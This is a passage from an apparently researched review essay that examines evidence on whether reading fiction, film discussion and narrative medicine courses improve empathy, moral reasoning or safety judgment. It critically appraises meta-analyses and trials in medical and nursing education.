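The advantage of reading fiction clearly depended on the comparison group. It was 0.23 over reading nothing, 0.31 over watching fiction (based on only 14 effects), and 0.10 over reading non-fiction (interval 0.02 to 0.18). The last figure is the relevant one for a teacher choosing between a novel and a well-written accident report. An advantage of 0.10 would put about 54 percent of fiction readers above the non-fiction readers' average.

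Even the estimated average of 0.14 may be too high. The average effect was 0.18 in published experiments and 0.04 in unpublished ones, and the interval for the unpublished ones included zero. The difference between the two just missed significance (p = 0.051). The typical experiment had about 50 people in each group, which gave it an 11 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.14. An 80 percent chance would take about 800 people in each group. With 50, a difference has to be about 0.4 to count as significant, nearly three times the estimated average. If journals prefer significant results, they will therefore mostly publish overestimates, which would produce a gap like this one. Wimmer and colleagues found no sign that researchers had adjusted their analyses to get significant results, but their tests could not rule out that disappointing experiments had gone unreported.

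Longer texts did not produce larger effects in these experiments. If reading fiction trained a skill, more reading should help more. A story may instead briefly put people in the mood to think about other minds, so that they do better on a test a few minutes later. This would be of little use to a nurse on a ward the following month. The experiments cannot settle which explanation is right, because most texts were between 1,500 and 6,000 words long, too short and too similar in length to test the effect of sustained reading.

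A second analysis covered the longer term by combining 114 studies of lifelong reading. People who had read more fiction scored higher on a range of tests, with an average correlation of 0.16. The correlation was 0.43 for verbal abilities, 0.11 for empathy and 0.08 for moral thinking, the only outcome for which the link was not significant. However, people with strong verbal skills probably enjoy novels more, so the correlations may reflect differences in who reads fiction rather than its effects.

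Wimmer, Currie and Friend (2021), in *Testing correlates of lifetime exposure to print fiction following a multi-method approach*, found that among 150 students, those who had read more fiction did no better on social or moral tests. A second study compared 66 fiction experts with 53 non-fiction experts and 77 people who seldom read, all aged 50 to 80. The fiction experts were more creative but no better at understanding others. Both groups of experts knew more about the world than the people who seldom read.

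### The larger estimate from 2026

A newer meta-analysis, *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction* (Liu, 2026), reports a larger average effect of 0.23, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.35, from 14 effects in 12 studies. The two intervals overlap, so the results do not contradict each other, but the smaller estimate deserves more trust.

Wimmer and colleagues preregistered their analysis, searched for unpublished work and, for the figure of 0.14, used only experiments that randomly assigned people to fiction or something else. Liu did not preregister, included only peer-reviewed articles, and mixed experiments with surveys, which are open to self-selection. Some of Liu's experimental effects do not compare fiction with anything else. One compares readers who were more absorbed in a story with less absorbed ones.

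Three of the 14 effects come from one survey of 602 people in China. One of these, the correlation between moral identity and helpful behaviour, does not involve reading. The three correlations are 0.207, 0.296 and 0.490. Even the smallest is about 0.42 when converted to the same scale as the other effects, yet Liu gives the average for this group as 0.20. An average cannot be lower than every number that goes into it, so the calculation contains a mistake.

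With so few effects, one unusual study can also change the average a lot. A Hungarian experiment in Liu's set reported an effect of 1.13, about eight times Wimmer's average, while the effect in a replication of Kidd and Castano was −0.02. Liu estimates that 85 percent of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The figure in Wimmer's analysis is 72 percent. Both are high, so neither average is a reliable guide to how a particular story will affect a particular class. Liu is cautious about the result and notes that the larger and preregistered studies tend to find smaller effects or none.

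### A whole book in seven days

Most of these experiments tested people straight after a short text, so defenders of fiction can fairly object that the reading was too brief to change anyone. *The effects of reading narrative fiction on social and moral cognition* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments, one with short texts and one with whole books. In the first, 340 people read a short piece of narrative fiction, narrative non-fiction or expository non-fiction, which explains a subject without telling a story. The three groups did not differ afterwards on any of the social or moral measures. In the second, the researchers assigned 104 other people to read an entire book of one of the three kinds over seven days, and tested them before, immediately after and a week later. Again, the groups did not differ in how their scores changed.

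Including narrative non-fiction separates the effect of reading a story from the effect of the story being made up. A course built on true accident narratives relies only on the first effect, while a science fiction course relies on both. There was no benefit from either effect here.

The second experiment rules out a large change, but with 104 people in three groups it could easily have missed a small one. If the groups were about equal, a simple comparison of two of them would have had a good chance of detecting a difference of around 0.7 standard deviations, but very little chance of detecting one of 0.14. Testing people beforehand would have helped somewhat. A week is also short compared with the months that some ethics courses last.

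Currie's *Papers on learning from fiction* includes two experiments, with 258 and 262 people, on whether a story's point of view affects social or moral thinking. Participants read a story in the first person, in the third person with access to the protagonist's thoughts, or in the third person from outside. The version made no reliable difference, so these results give teachers no reason to prefer a story told from inside a character's head. There was also no sign that the story affected readers' thinking through transportation (absorption in the story) or identification with the protagonist.

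### Stories and giving

A decision about money is a little closer to conduct than a test score is. In *Engaging Charitable Giving*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues compared the effects of a story and an argument. People recruited online read a philosophical argument for giving to charity, a narrative about a child whose life donations had improved, both, or an unrelated text such as a passage from a school physics book. In three of the four experiments, they then had a 10 percent chance of winning $10 and could promise part of it to charity. Those who had read the narrative, with or without the argument, promised about a dollar more on average than those who read the unrelated text. The argument alone had less effect.

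A story may therefore move people when an argument does not, as Nussbaum would expect. However, the narrative, unlike the physics passage, also included the information that donations can transform a particular child's life.

In 2022, Aino Petterson, Currie and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a story from the effect of the information in it, in preregistered experiments that Currie also summarises. In the first, 363 people read a fictional story about a monkey's plight or one of two non-fiction texts about a monkey. The story made readers no more concerned about animal welfare, and no more willing to donate to an animal charity, than the non-fiction did. When 121 others read either the story or a true narrative unrelated to animals, the story readers were more concerned and more willing to donate. This difference seems to come from reading about the monkey at all, whether in fiction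 or non-fiction. The effect was also unreliable, since a harsher story produced no benefit over an unrelated text among 184 people. In the last experiment, with 290 people, fiction raised concern for animals but left willingness to donate unchanged.

The split between concern and donation in that last experiment fits Rest's point that moral sensitivity and moral action are separate. Giving away part of a windfall is also an easy test. An engineer who asks for a release date to be moved has to use up weeks of colleagues' time and lose some goodwill, and none of these experiments asked participants to make a sacrifice close to that.

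### False facts from fiction

Researchers who look for benefits of fiction tend not to measure its harms. Only about a fifth of the effects in Wimmer's analysis of experiments concerned undesirable outcomes such as prejudice. The analysis also left out the best-known experiments on misinformation because they had no comparison group that did not read fiction.

The psychologist Elizabeth Marsh ran several laboratory experiments on fiction. In *Learning Facts from Fiction* (2003), she and her colleagues gave students short stories in which characters mentioned facts, some of them wrong, and later gave them a general knowledge test. Students who had read a wrong fact were more likely to give it as their answer. They often knew that the story had contained it, but many also believed they had known it before the experiment, and so had no reason to check it.

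Marsh and Lisa Fazio then tested remedies in *Learning Errors from Fiction* (2006). Warning students beforehand that the stories contained errors did not help, and neither did easier stories, which should have left readers more attention for checking. Students picked up fewer errors when they had to press a key each time they noticed one, but they still picked up some. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter found in 2007 that a story's false claims influenced readers' beliefs more after two weeks than immediately after reading.

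These experiments support part of Currie's worry about how carelessly people check fiction, using simple stories rather than difficult literary ones. They do not show that fiction misinforms on balance, because readers learn correct facts from stories in the same way. Wimmer and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the beliefs people take from fiction are more often right than wrong. In a safety course, whether a story misinforms students depends on the text. A teacher can check a five-page story about an infusion pump with an engineer who builds them, and can have students mark every technical claim they doubt as they read, much as Marsh and Fazio had readers do with a key. Only announcing at the start that the story is fiction is similar to the warning that failed in the laboratory.

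### Killer robots

The study closest to the subject of AI is *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), by political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter. They surveyed Americans about weapons that would select and attack targets without human control, and about films featuring frightening armed machines. People who had seen more of these films were more opposed to the weapons.

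*The Terminator* may shape opinion on defence policy, but this finding doesn't prove it. Respondents had chosen for themselves which films to watch, and people who already distrust armed machines may enjoy films that match their views. Age, sex and political interest could also affect both viewing and opinion.

Even a proven effect on opposition would not show that the viewers' judgment had improved. A person can oppose autonomous weapons because they might misidentify civilians or because they might rebel and exterminate humanity, and a survey question about support or opposition records the same answer for both. Yet people with these two concerns would look for different faults in a targeting system. To measure safety judgment, a researcher would have to ask participants what could go wrong and how likely it is, then compare their answers with what is known about such systems.

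### From general readers to professionals

Hardly any of this research involved doctors or engineers at work. Most samples in Wimmer's analyses had an average age between about 20 and 34, and many consisted of students or people who take online surveys for a small payment. The average effect was similar for students (0.12) and other members of the public (0.15), and it did not vary significantly with age. This gives some reason to expect a similarly small effect in professionals who read a story on their own. A large effect would need a special explanation, such as people being more affected by stories about their own work than by stories about strangers.

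Van Kuijk and colleagues doubted from the start that one passage of fiction could add much to the practice ordinary adults get at understanding other people in daily life. That doubt applies more strongly to a doctor who has spent twenty years recognizing fear in patients, and perhaps less to a programmer who seldom meets a user.

The experiments are a poor guide to courses, which involve much more than reading a text. Wimmer and colleagues excluded the one study they found that combined fiction with group discussion, so their average covers only reading without discussion. Narrative medicine workshops add discussion and writing, and medical schools that train empathy often add practice with patients or actors. The laboratory results therefore cannot show that such teaching fails. They do suggest that if it works, much of the benefit probably comes from the discussion and practice, and that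 assigning a novel without any follow-up would have very little effect.

Also, none of Wimmer's six outcome categories covers noticing hazards or estimating risks. A programmer could correctly name the emotion in all 36 photographs and still approve a machine that relies only on software to prevent an overdose.

The findings on false facts probably apply to technologists better than the findings on empathy do. A specialist will catch some of the mistakes in a story about her own field, although Marsh's students repeated errors about fairly well-known facts. Outside that field, she is a general reader. People who build AI systems are often in this position because they have to anticipate harm in hospitals, courts and power stations where they have never worked. A novelist's invented account of how a hospital ward runs at night may be the most detailed one they have read.

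## Controlled studies of stories in medical and nursing education

Courses could plausibly have a larger effect than the reading that psychologists tested in the laboratory, because they add lectures, discussion and writing. Medical and nursing schools have run many of the studies that compare students who took such courses with students who took something else. The older studies below measured moral reasoning, and the newer ones measured empathy.

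### Lectures and case discussions

A case history is a simple story, with a patient, a problem and a decision. *The effect of teaching medical ethics on medical students' moral reasoning* (Self, Wolinsky and Baldwin, 1989) compared medical students who discussed cases, students who heard lectures, and a control group. Both taught groups improved significantly more in moral reasoning than the control group. The case-discussion group finished with higher scores than the lecture group (p ≤ 0.03), but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for scores on the first test (p ≤ 0.18), so much of it seems to have existed from the start.

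Students taught ethics by either method clearly did better than students taught none. The evidence favoring the story format depended on ignoring differences in students' starting levels. The two methods may still differ, since a p-value of 0.18 is compatible with a modest advantage for cases.

The same group compared taught and untaught students again, using a different test. In *Evaluation of teaching medical ethics by an assessment of moral reasoning* (Self, Baldwin and Wolinsky, 1992), students who took an ethics course ended with higher scores than those who did not, and the difference was clearer after subtracting their initial scores. *The moral development of medical students* (Self, Schrader and colleagues, 1993) suggests that medical students do not improve much on their own. Scores rose by an average of 18.5 points between the first and fourth years, on a measure where students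 scored between 315 and 482, and the rise was not significant. This third study was only a pilot, but it makes it less likely that the taught students in the other two studies improved simply because they were maturing.

### The film course

Self and Baldwin also described the film elective mentioned earlier, a lunchtime course with no lectures, in *Teaching Medical Humanities Through Film Discussions* (1990). Eighteen first- and second-year students registered, and others dropped in. Most of the films were about prejudice, free speech, homelessness or the way advertisers portray women, rather than hospitals.

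One week the class watched *Walls and Walls*, a ten-minute animated film about barriers. The students discussed physical walls, then headphones, then medical technology that comes between doctors and patients. Eventually they turned to the rifts between first- and second-year students and between students and teachers, and worked out steps to reduce both. Self and Baldwin believed the discussion influenced what students did afterwards. It is a good example of people noticing a problem nobody had set them, though a teacher might have got the same list by asking directly what barriers there were in the school.

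The 1990 article relied on the instructor's impressions and students' own reports. In 1993, Self, Baldwin and Olivarez published a controlled study of film discussion in which 48 medical students took one quarter of it, 37 took two and 29 took none. They compared the groups using the Defining Issues Test, which scores how people rank the reasons in a dilemma. Scores rose significantly among the film students but not among the other 29.

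That pattern would appear quite often even if the films had no effect. Suppose 48 film students and 29 others both gained 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 11 points in individual gains. The gain would be significant in the larger group (p about 0.015) but not in the smaller one (p about 0.06). A small group needs a larger gain to reach significance, so the researcher has to compare the two gains directly. With 85 film students and 29 others, that comparison would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, which is nearly twice the effect of discussing dilemmas in the review of moral education cited earlier.

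The students had also chosen whether to take the course, so self-selection may explain part of any difference. The comparison between one quarter and two has the same weakness, because the students who returned for a second quarter had probably benefited most from the first.

The course was meant to develop caring and sensitivity, whereas the Defining Issues Test gives higher scores for appeals to principle. If film discussion did raise the scores, a likely reason is that students spent many hours arguing about hard questions, in which case other material might have worked as well. The study had no group that held the same discussions without films, so it cannot show whether the films themselves made a difference.

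### Three favourable studies of narrative medicine

More recent studies have mostly tested narrative medicine, usually with a version of the Jefferson Scale of Empathy, on which students rate their own attitudes. Three of them report moderate to very large gains.

*Narrative medicine as a teaching strategy for nursing students* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2023) followed 85 final-year students through a year of hospital placements in Jiangsu, China. The 43 in the narrative group attended a three-and-a-half-hour seminar, with a lecture on narrative medicine and empathy, a close reading and an introduction to writing. Every two weeks for the rest of the year, they wrote a story from the ward, on prompts such as a warm moment with a patient or the qualities they admired in a colleague. The researchers commented on each piece and shared the best ones with the class. The 42 in the comparison group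 kept the usual placement diary.

Over the year, the narrative group's empathy score rose from 89.6 to 99.4, and the comparison group's from 88.7 to 92.2. On a professionalism scale that runs from 20 to 100, the narrative group's score rose from 65.0 to 68.7 and the comparison group's from 63.8 to 64.5. The groups differed more on a scale of "humanistic care", where the narrative group gained 10.1 points out of a possible 180 and the comparison group lost 1.0. At the end, the groups were about 0.5 standard deviations apart on empathy, 0.6 on professionalism and 0.7 on humanistic care.

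Both groups wrote regularly in a diary about their placements, which makes this a better comparison than most. The random assignment is weak, because the researchers drew lots between only two schools, and everyone at one school received the teaching and no one at the other did. Drawing lots balances groups only when there are many units to assign. Better ward supervisors at one school, or a bad winter at the other's hospital, would have affected one whole group. No statistical adjustment can separate such influences from the effect of the course, and Xue and colleagues analysed the results as if they had randomised 85 individuals.

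The feedback may also have affected the answers. When a student's story left out feelings, the researchers asked what the student had first felt on hearing about the patient's experience, and they returned stories that only listed events. After a year of this, students knew what a caring nurse was supposed to write, so self-report bias is a particular concern.

Zhao, Ouyang and colleagues (2023), in *Role of narrative medicine-based education in cultivating empathy in residents*, randomly assigned 230 trainee doctors on a neurology rotation in Henan, China, to two groups. One group of 116 received narrative medicine teaching, and the other 114 had only the usual training. The teaching lasted an hour a week for two months and included lectures, films, readings and discussions. Each trainee also wrote a weekly "parallel record", a personal account of a patient's illness to accompany the official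 notes. The average empathy score rose from 110.6 to 122.6, about one standard deviation.

However, Zhao and colleagues gave the empathy questionnaire only to the narrative group. Despite the random assignment, the empathy result is therefore a before-and-after comparison of 116 people with no control group, and the gain includes any effect of other changes during the rotation.

The researchers gave both groups a test of neurology knowledge and skills, which provides the study's only randomised comparison. The narrative group averaged 74.3 out of 100 and the other group 69.1. A real difference would be interesting because a doctor who listens more closely might also take a better history. But the abstract reports the difference as not significant, while the results section reports it as significant. The test statistic printed beside the empathy scores, 4.399, matches the value that the knowledge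 scores produce, which suggests that somebody mixed up the two results. The narrative group's extra weekly hour with senior doctors could also explain its higher mark.

Daryazadeh, Adibi and colleagues (2020) found the largest gain in empathy. In *Impact of a narrative medicine program on reflective capacity and empathy*, they studied 135 interns in two consecutive groups on an internal medicine rotation in Isfahan, Iran. The first 66 interns had no extra teaching. The other 69 attended seven two-hour sessions, where they read, wrote and discussed stories about patients in small groups. On a version of the Jefferson empathy scale that runs from 20 to 100, the taught group's score rose from 73.9 to 94.9, while the untaught group's rose from 75.9 to 76.4.

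At the end the groups were nearly three standard deviations apart, a very rare effect size in education. The taught group's average of 94.9 means that the typical intern gave the most empathetic possible answer to about three quarters of the questions and the next best to the rest. The table of results lists the group's lowest score as 95, which is impossible because it is higher than the average. Even if that is a misprint, scores clustered near the top of the scale seem more likely to come from students who learned the right answers than from students who changed to varying degrees.

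Two raters also scored the interns' written reflections from 5 to 20, so this measure did not depend on self-rating. The taught group's average rose from 7.6 to 15.8, while the other group's stayed at about 7. The taught interns clearly learned to write better reflections. But Daryazadeh and colleagues had chosen the scoring guide for teaching as well as assessment, so the higher scores show that the interns learned what the course taught, but not that they listened differently to patients.

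The interns' supervisor assigned them to rotations at random, which avoids the bias that arises when participants volunteer. But the taught group worked on the ward later than the comparison group, and anything that changed in between could have affected the scores.

### Less favourable results

*Balint groups and narrative medicine compared to a control condition* (Lemogne, Buffel du Vaure and colleagues, 2020) analysed results from 362 medical students in Paris. The medical school randomly assigns fourth-year students to take three blocks of teaching in different orders, and the researchers used these assignments to form their groups. During the same months, 120 students had narrative medicine, 125 attended Balint groups and 117 had neither. In a Balint group, clinicians meet regularly with a trained leader to talk about a patient who has moved or upset them. This is also a kind of storytelling,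 but the stories come from the members' own work.

The narrative medicine students had a two-hour lecture, five 90-minute sessions of reading and writing, and about five hours of homework. Their average empathy score fell by 0.6 points, while the control group's fell by 2.4, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). The Balint group's score rose by 0.3 points, which did differ significantly from the control group's change (p = 0.038).

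Lemogne and colleagues compared Balint groups and narrative medicine directly and found no significant difference (p = 0.43). Concluding that Balint groups work and narrative medicine doesn't would therefore repeat the mistake in the film study. The results allow for a narrative medicine effect anywhere from slightly negative to about 4.4 points in its favour, which includes a small but useful benefit and excludes an advantage like the 6.3 points in Xue's study.

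Zhao's trainees in Henan and the students in Paris started at almost the same score, 110.6 and 110.7, and both had roughly two months of teaching. The Henan group gained 12 points, while the Paris group lost slightly. Differences in culture or stage of training might explain some of this. The Paris study also shows that a comparison group can guard against underestimating a benefit. A before-and-after study there would have suggested that narrative medicine did nothing or slight harm, when the students may have been better off with it than without it.

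The three groups in the Paris study were learning different medical subjects at the time, so the difference in results could have come from a block on internal medicine rather than from the Balint groups. A technical fault also removed one of the twenty questions, the one about standing in patients' shoes.

A smaller study in Singapore found no benefit either. *Applying narrative medicine to prepare empathetic healthcare providers in undergraduate pharmacy education* (Han, Barton and colleagues, 2024) compared 112 first-year pharmacy students with 31 classmates who volunteered for three workshops. The workshops used videos, poems and extracts from novels about people such as carers of patients with schizophrenia. Total empathy scores barely changed in either group, which is notable because volunteers usually make a course look better than it is.

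On one part of the scale, "standing in patient's shoes", the workshop group's score fell from 8.4 to 7.4 while the other group's rose from 8.0 to 8.5. The result only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and Han and colleagues tested several scores, so it may be due to chance. But in interviews, the students said they better appreciated how complex it is to understand a patient's point of view. A student who has just learned this might honestly rate it as harder to do. If so, an improvement in judgment appeared on the questionnaire as a loss of empathy. Safety teaching could easily have the same effect, since an engineer who has read about several accidents should perhaps be less confident of spotting the next one.

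| Study | Taught group | Comparison | Change in empathy, taught | Change in empathy, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 43 nursing students at one school | 42 at another school, with ordinary diaries | +9.8 | +3.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 116 trainee doctors | None for empathy | +12.0 | Not measured |
| Daryazadeh and colleagues | 69 interns | 66 earlier interns, no extra teaching | +21.0 (scale of 20 to 100) | +0.5 |
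| Lemogne and colleagues | 120 medical students | 117 students, no empathy teaching | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| Han and colleagues | 31 volunteers | 112 classmates | −0.4 | −0.9 |

All the scales run from 20 to 140 except the one in Isfahan. The studies with the weakest comparisons found the largest gains, and a meta-analysis shows a similar pattern. In *Educational efficacy of medical humanities in empathy of medical students*, Zhang, Pang and Duan (2023) combined 15 studies of humanities courses. The average effect was 1.33 standard deviations when they compared students before and after a course. It was 0.67 in the five studies they classed as randomised trials, with an interval from just below zero to 1.35.

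Even 0.67 is probably too high. Zhang and colleagues counted the Isfahan study as a randomised trial, and its very large effect raises the average of the five. The scores they list for the other four suggest an average between 0.2 and 0.3. One of these is a Taiwanese trial of storytelling with 207 medical students, in which the two groups finished at 69.7 and 69.4. For the Paris trial, they list only scores from before the teaching began, so its actual result may not have been included in the calculation.

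### What 111 trials of empathy training found

Narrative courses are a small part of empathy training in health care. Ngo, Sokolovic and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review identifying effective teaching methods and their combinations*, gathered 111 randomised trials of empathy training for doctors and medical students, with 11,111 participants. Their definition of empathy includes both understanding patients and responding well to them, so it covers skills such as active listening and avoiding jargon. The average effect was d = 0.50, with a 95% interval of 0.40 to 0.60. An earlier meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of empathy training in health care* (Paulus and Meinken, 2022), found a similar average effect of 0.58 across 13 studies. Neither the content of the training nor the method explained why effects varied between those studies.

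Ngo and colleagues had many more trials, so they could look harder for such explanations. They sorted the teaching into five methods: instruction (lectures or written information), rehearsal (practising the skill, often in role-play), reflection (discussion and thinking about one's own experience), observation (watching others or being exposed to a patient's perspective), and feedback (comments on the individual's performance). Most courses combined several methods.

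| Method | Average effect with it | Average effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.59 (88 trials) | 0.24 (21 trials) |
| Rehearsal | 0.49 (89 trials) | 0.55 (20 trials) |
| Reflection | 0.48 (64 trials) | 0.53 (45 trials) |
| Observation | 0.50 (59 trials) | 0.50 (50 trials) |
| Feedback | 0.50 (68 trials) | 0.52 (41 trials) |

Only instruction made a significant difference. This is some evidence against the idea that empathy has to come from emotional experience rather than instruction. It is not conclusive, because lectures were not randomly assigned to trials, and the trials that included them may have differed in other ways.

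The choice of comparison group and of measure mattered as much as any teaching method.

| Feature of the trial | Trials | Average effect (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with no training | 47 | 0.71 | 0.49 to 0.93 |
| Compared with training on another subject | 21 | 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.50 |
| Compared with the usual teaching | 41 | 0.37 | 0.25 to 0.49 |
| Independent observers scored performance | 72 | 0.67 | 0.52 to 0.83 |
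| Patients or others rated the doctor | 23 | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.34 |
| Doctors or students rated themselves | 10 | 0.12 | −0.10 to 0.33 |

(A few figures in the article's text differ slightly from those in its table of results, which are the ones used here.)

The effect was 0.71 compared with no training and about 0.36 compared with other teaching, which suggests that roughly half of the apparent benefit comes from receiving any organised teaching. A school that already teaches communication should expect an effect of about 0.36.

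Trained observers saw the largest improvement, while self-ratings changed least, even though they are the easiest scores to inflate. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the observers' checklists often closely matched what the students had been taught. If a course teaches students to ask what the patient is worried about, and the checklist has a box for that question, the score will go up. Patients, who had no checklist, noticed a smaller change than the observers did.

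The results of individual trials also depend heavily on the measure. Lemogne's group mentions a German trial in which skills training improved performance with actor-patients but not self-rated empathy. The group's own earlier trial of Balint groups found an improvement in self-rated empathy but not in performance with actor-patients. The two kinds of teaching may have changed different things, or each may have suited one kind of test.

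The narrative medicine studies in China and Iran relied on self-ratings of empathy and reported gains several times larger than 0.12, the average for randomised trials with self-ratings. Their results therefore call for caution. However, that average is uncertain because it comes from only ten trials, which may not be typical, since Ngo's group used self-ratings only when a trial had no better measure. The group also stopped searching in October 2022, before Xue's and Zhao's studies appeared.

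The overall figure of 0.50 is also uncertain. The results varied far more than chance would produce, and more than half of the trials had a high risk of bias, though these did not find larger effects than the others. A statistical test also indicated publication bias, which Ngo and colleagues warn could have inflated the average. But the standard method for estimating missing results placed 15 of them above the average rather than below it, so the test result may have some other cause, such as a few trials with extreme results.

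### Where a story fits among the methods

Ngo's group then ranked combinations of methods with a network meta-analysis, which compares courses that no trial has tested against each other. If course A beats no training by 0.6 in some trials and course B beats it by 0.4 in others, A is probably better than B by about 0.2. The analysis does this for all the combinations at once and scores each from 0 to 100, with a higher score for a combination more likely to be among the best.

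Instruction with rehearsal ranked first of 21 combinations, with a score of 96, followed by instruction with reflection at 86. The next three all combined instruction, rehearsal and observation with reflection, feedback or both.

Both methods are common, which weakens this evidence. Fifteen of the 21 combinations include instruction, so five drawn at random would all include it about one time in seven. Thirteen include rehearsal, so at least four of a random five would include it about one time in three. The simpler comparison above independently supports instruction, because courses that used it did better, but it does not support rehearsal.

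The ranking is also unstable. The estimated effect of instruction with rehearsal is 2.08, with an interval from 1.05 to 3.11. Adding reflection to that pair drops its score from 96 to 47. This is probably because few trials tested the leading pairs and some of those trials had unusually large effects, not because discussing a role-play afterward makes it less effective.

This scheme has no separate category for stories. A short talk followed by discussion of a patient's story would count as instruction with reflection, which ranks second. Xue's course added individual comments on the writing, and that combination ranks thirteenth. Zhao's course added films, which would probably count as observation. Instruction with reflection and observation ranks last of the 21, level with the usual teaching. The ranking therefore can't reliably show whether narrative medicine works, because courses that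 look much alike rank second and last.

In-person group training had an average effect of 0.66, compared with 0.21 for online or independent study. More sessions did not bring larger effects. A reading group resembles in-person training more than a novel assigned as homework does, so an hour of discussion may well help students more than an extra book.

*Does watching a movie improve empathy?* (Ahmadzadeh, Nasr Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in Tehran that tested a story with and without instruction. The story was *The Doctor* (1991), a film about an arrogant surgeon who develops throat cancer and learns what it is like to be a patient. The researchers randomly assigned hospital wards, so that 23 medical students saw the film, 42 attended a three-hour communication workshop, 22 did both and 46 did neither. The workshop leader asked students about their own experiences as patients,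 explained what empathy is and why it matters, and showed two short role-plays for them to criticise.

| Group | Before | Straight after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film only | 107.1 | 117.0 | 110.3 |
| Workshop only | 101.7 | 108.6 | 106.2 |
| Film and workshop | 97.8 | 108.7 | 106.8 |
| Neither | 101.5 | 101.0 | 100.5 |

The film alone produced a larger immediate gain than the workshop alone, but the film group had lost two thirds of its gain a month later. The workshop group kept about two thirds of its smaller gain, and the students who had both kept most of theirs. These results fit the suspicion from laboratory studies that a story makes people temporarily receptive. They also suggest teaching something definite while people are still receptive.

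The evidence for this is thin. The group that had both the film and the workshop started with the lowest scores, so it had the most room to improve, and its advantage over the workshop alone was not significant. Some wards refused to release their students, and only about twenty people in each film group completed the questionnaires. The measure was again a self-rating. But the design suits the question, and larger trials could copy it.

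If instruction and practice produce most of the benefit, a story is best used to give them a subject. After reading about a nurse who ignored an alarm, students could learn why people stop responding to frequent alarms, and then rehearse telling a senior colleague that the settings need to change. An engineering class could study the Therac-25 in the same way and rehearse arguing in a meeting to keep the hardware interlock. The trials of empathy training make this a sensible guess, but they did not test whether anyone became better at noticing a hazard, or compare the same instruction and rehearsal with and without a story.

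## Reviews of whether humanities teaching changes clinical practice

Few of the studies above followed students for long after the teaching ended, and a higher empathy score does little for patients unless it lasts and changes how doctors treat them. Several reviews have examined whether the teaching has these effects. Most cover the medical humanities, a broad field that includes narrative medicine and uses literature, film, history, philosophy and visual art to teach doctors and nurses.

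### Nine articles out of 245

Ousager and Johannessen (2010), in *Humanities in Undergraduate Medical Education*, searched a large medical database for articles published from 2000 to 2008 and sorted the 245 they found by main purpose. Of these, 68 were arguments for teaching medical students the humanities, 156 described courses, sometimes with a student survey or a short-term test, and 12 expressed doubts. Only nine tried to document a long-term effect on doctors' work, and they did not necessarily find one.

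One doubter asked in a letter to the *BMJ* what evidence showed that schools could instil ethical principles in students aged twenty or over, and suggested that students might be learning to conceal bad behaviour instead. A questionnaire about attitudes could not distinguish between these two outcomes.

A later search found much the same. Taylor, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating humanities curricula in medical education*, read 156 articles, of which 108 were commentaries or reflections. The other 48 described actual teaching, but 26 reported no formal evaluation and 12 reported only student satisfaction. The remaining ten measured impact in some other way, but none assessed the effect on patients.

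### Attitudes and observation

*The effectiveness of arts-based interventions in medical education* (Perry, Maffulli and colleagues, 2011) excluded opinion pieces and found 15 studies that evaluated teaching through the arts. All 15 reported benefits, but none examined behaviour towards patients. The studies of attitudes relied on students' own opinions of how they had changed, and many described their methods too briefly for anyone to judge them. In one study, 20 students spent a "day of suffering" with literature on the subject. Afterwards they said it had helped them reflect on the value of medicine, but did not list a better understanding of other people's suffering among the benefits.

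Perry and colleagues found stronger evidence that looking at art improves observation. In one experiment at Yale, researchers randomly assigned 90 medical students to ordinary clinical tutorials, lectures on X-ray images, or a session in which each student studied a painting for ten minutes and then described it in detail to four others. Before and after the teaching, the students had three minutes to describe a photograph of a person with a medical disorder, and the researchers counted the features they recorded. The groups scored similarly before the teaching, but the art group scored higher afterward. A repeat with 86 students the following year gave similar results.

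This is closer to safety judgment than an empathy score is, because the students had to notice things that nobody had pointed out. However, both the practice and the test consisted of describing pictures. Another study in the review, with 38 students, compared art sessions with sessions on clinical photographs and cases. The clinical sessions seemed to improve students' pattern recognition more, probably because the material looked more like what they would see at work. The art sessions made them more alert to emotion and body language. By the same reasoning, engineers who need to spot faults in a design should probably practise on designs.

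### Where the evidence stops

Remein and colleagues (2020) reviewed 55 narrative medicine programmes. As Tsevat and colleagues note, most of the programmes taught medical trainees, and all of them included close reading. The programmes' aims included empathy, communication, teamwork and protection against burnout. In *Evaluation of learning outcomes of humanities curricula in medical students*, Coronado-Vázquez, Antón-Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) describe both the evaluation methods and the programme outcomes in the review as "underdeveloped".

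Hoang, Monrouxe and colleagues (2022), in *Medical Humanities Education and Its Influence on Students' Outcomes in Taiwan*, graded 17 studies on Kirkpatrick's four levels, dividing the second level (learning) into attitudes and skills. All 17 reported students' reactions, the first level, and nine reported nothing further. Of the other eight, six reported changed attitudes and four reported new knowledge or skills, including two that reported both. None reported on the third level, behaviour at work, or the fourth, results for patients and organisations.

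Hoang and colleagues also rated how convincing each study was, and their descriptions of these ratings sound more favourable than the grading on Kirkpatrick's levels. They describe ten studies as suggesting that students treated patients more humanely. But one of the ten measured students' marks in psychiatry, and most of the others used questionnaires, interviews or written work, so the Kirkpatrick grading is the better guide to whether the teaching changed clinical practice.

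Coronado-Vázquez and colleagues also judged the evidence weak in their 2023 review of reviews. Their finding adds little independent support, because four of the seven reviews they covered are those by Ousager, Perry, Remein, Hoang and their colleagues. They gave the Remein and Hoang reviews their lowest reliability rating, mainly because neither review assessed the risk of bias in the studies it included. These low ratings for the reviews' methods don't mean that the courses failed.

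### Practising clinicians

A September 2026 review by Serna-Menor, Hervás-Pérez and colleagues, *Educational and Professional Development Interventions to Strengthen Empathy, Compassion, and Relational Care*, does include observed behaviour and patients' ratings. It covers 33 studies in which practising health professionals received training and a comparison group received something else or nothing. In several trials, observers saw trained clinicians respond better to patients' emotions, but patients and families noticed less of a difference. In one study, clinicians used most of the trust-building behaviours they had been taught, but their patients' overall trust did not clearly improve.

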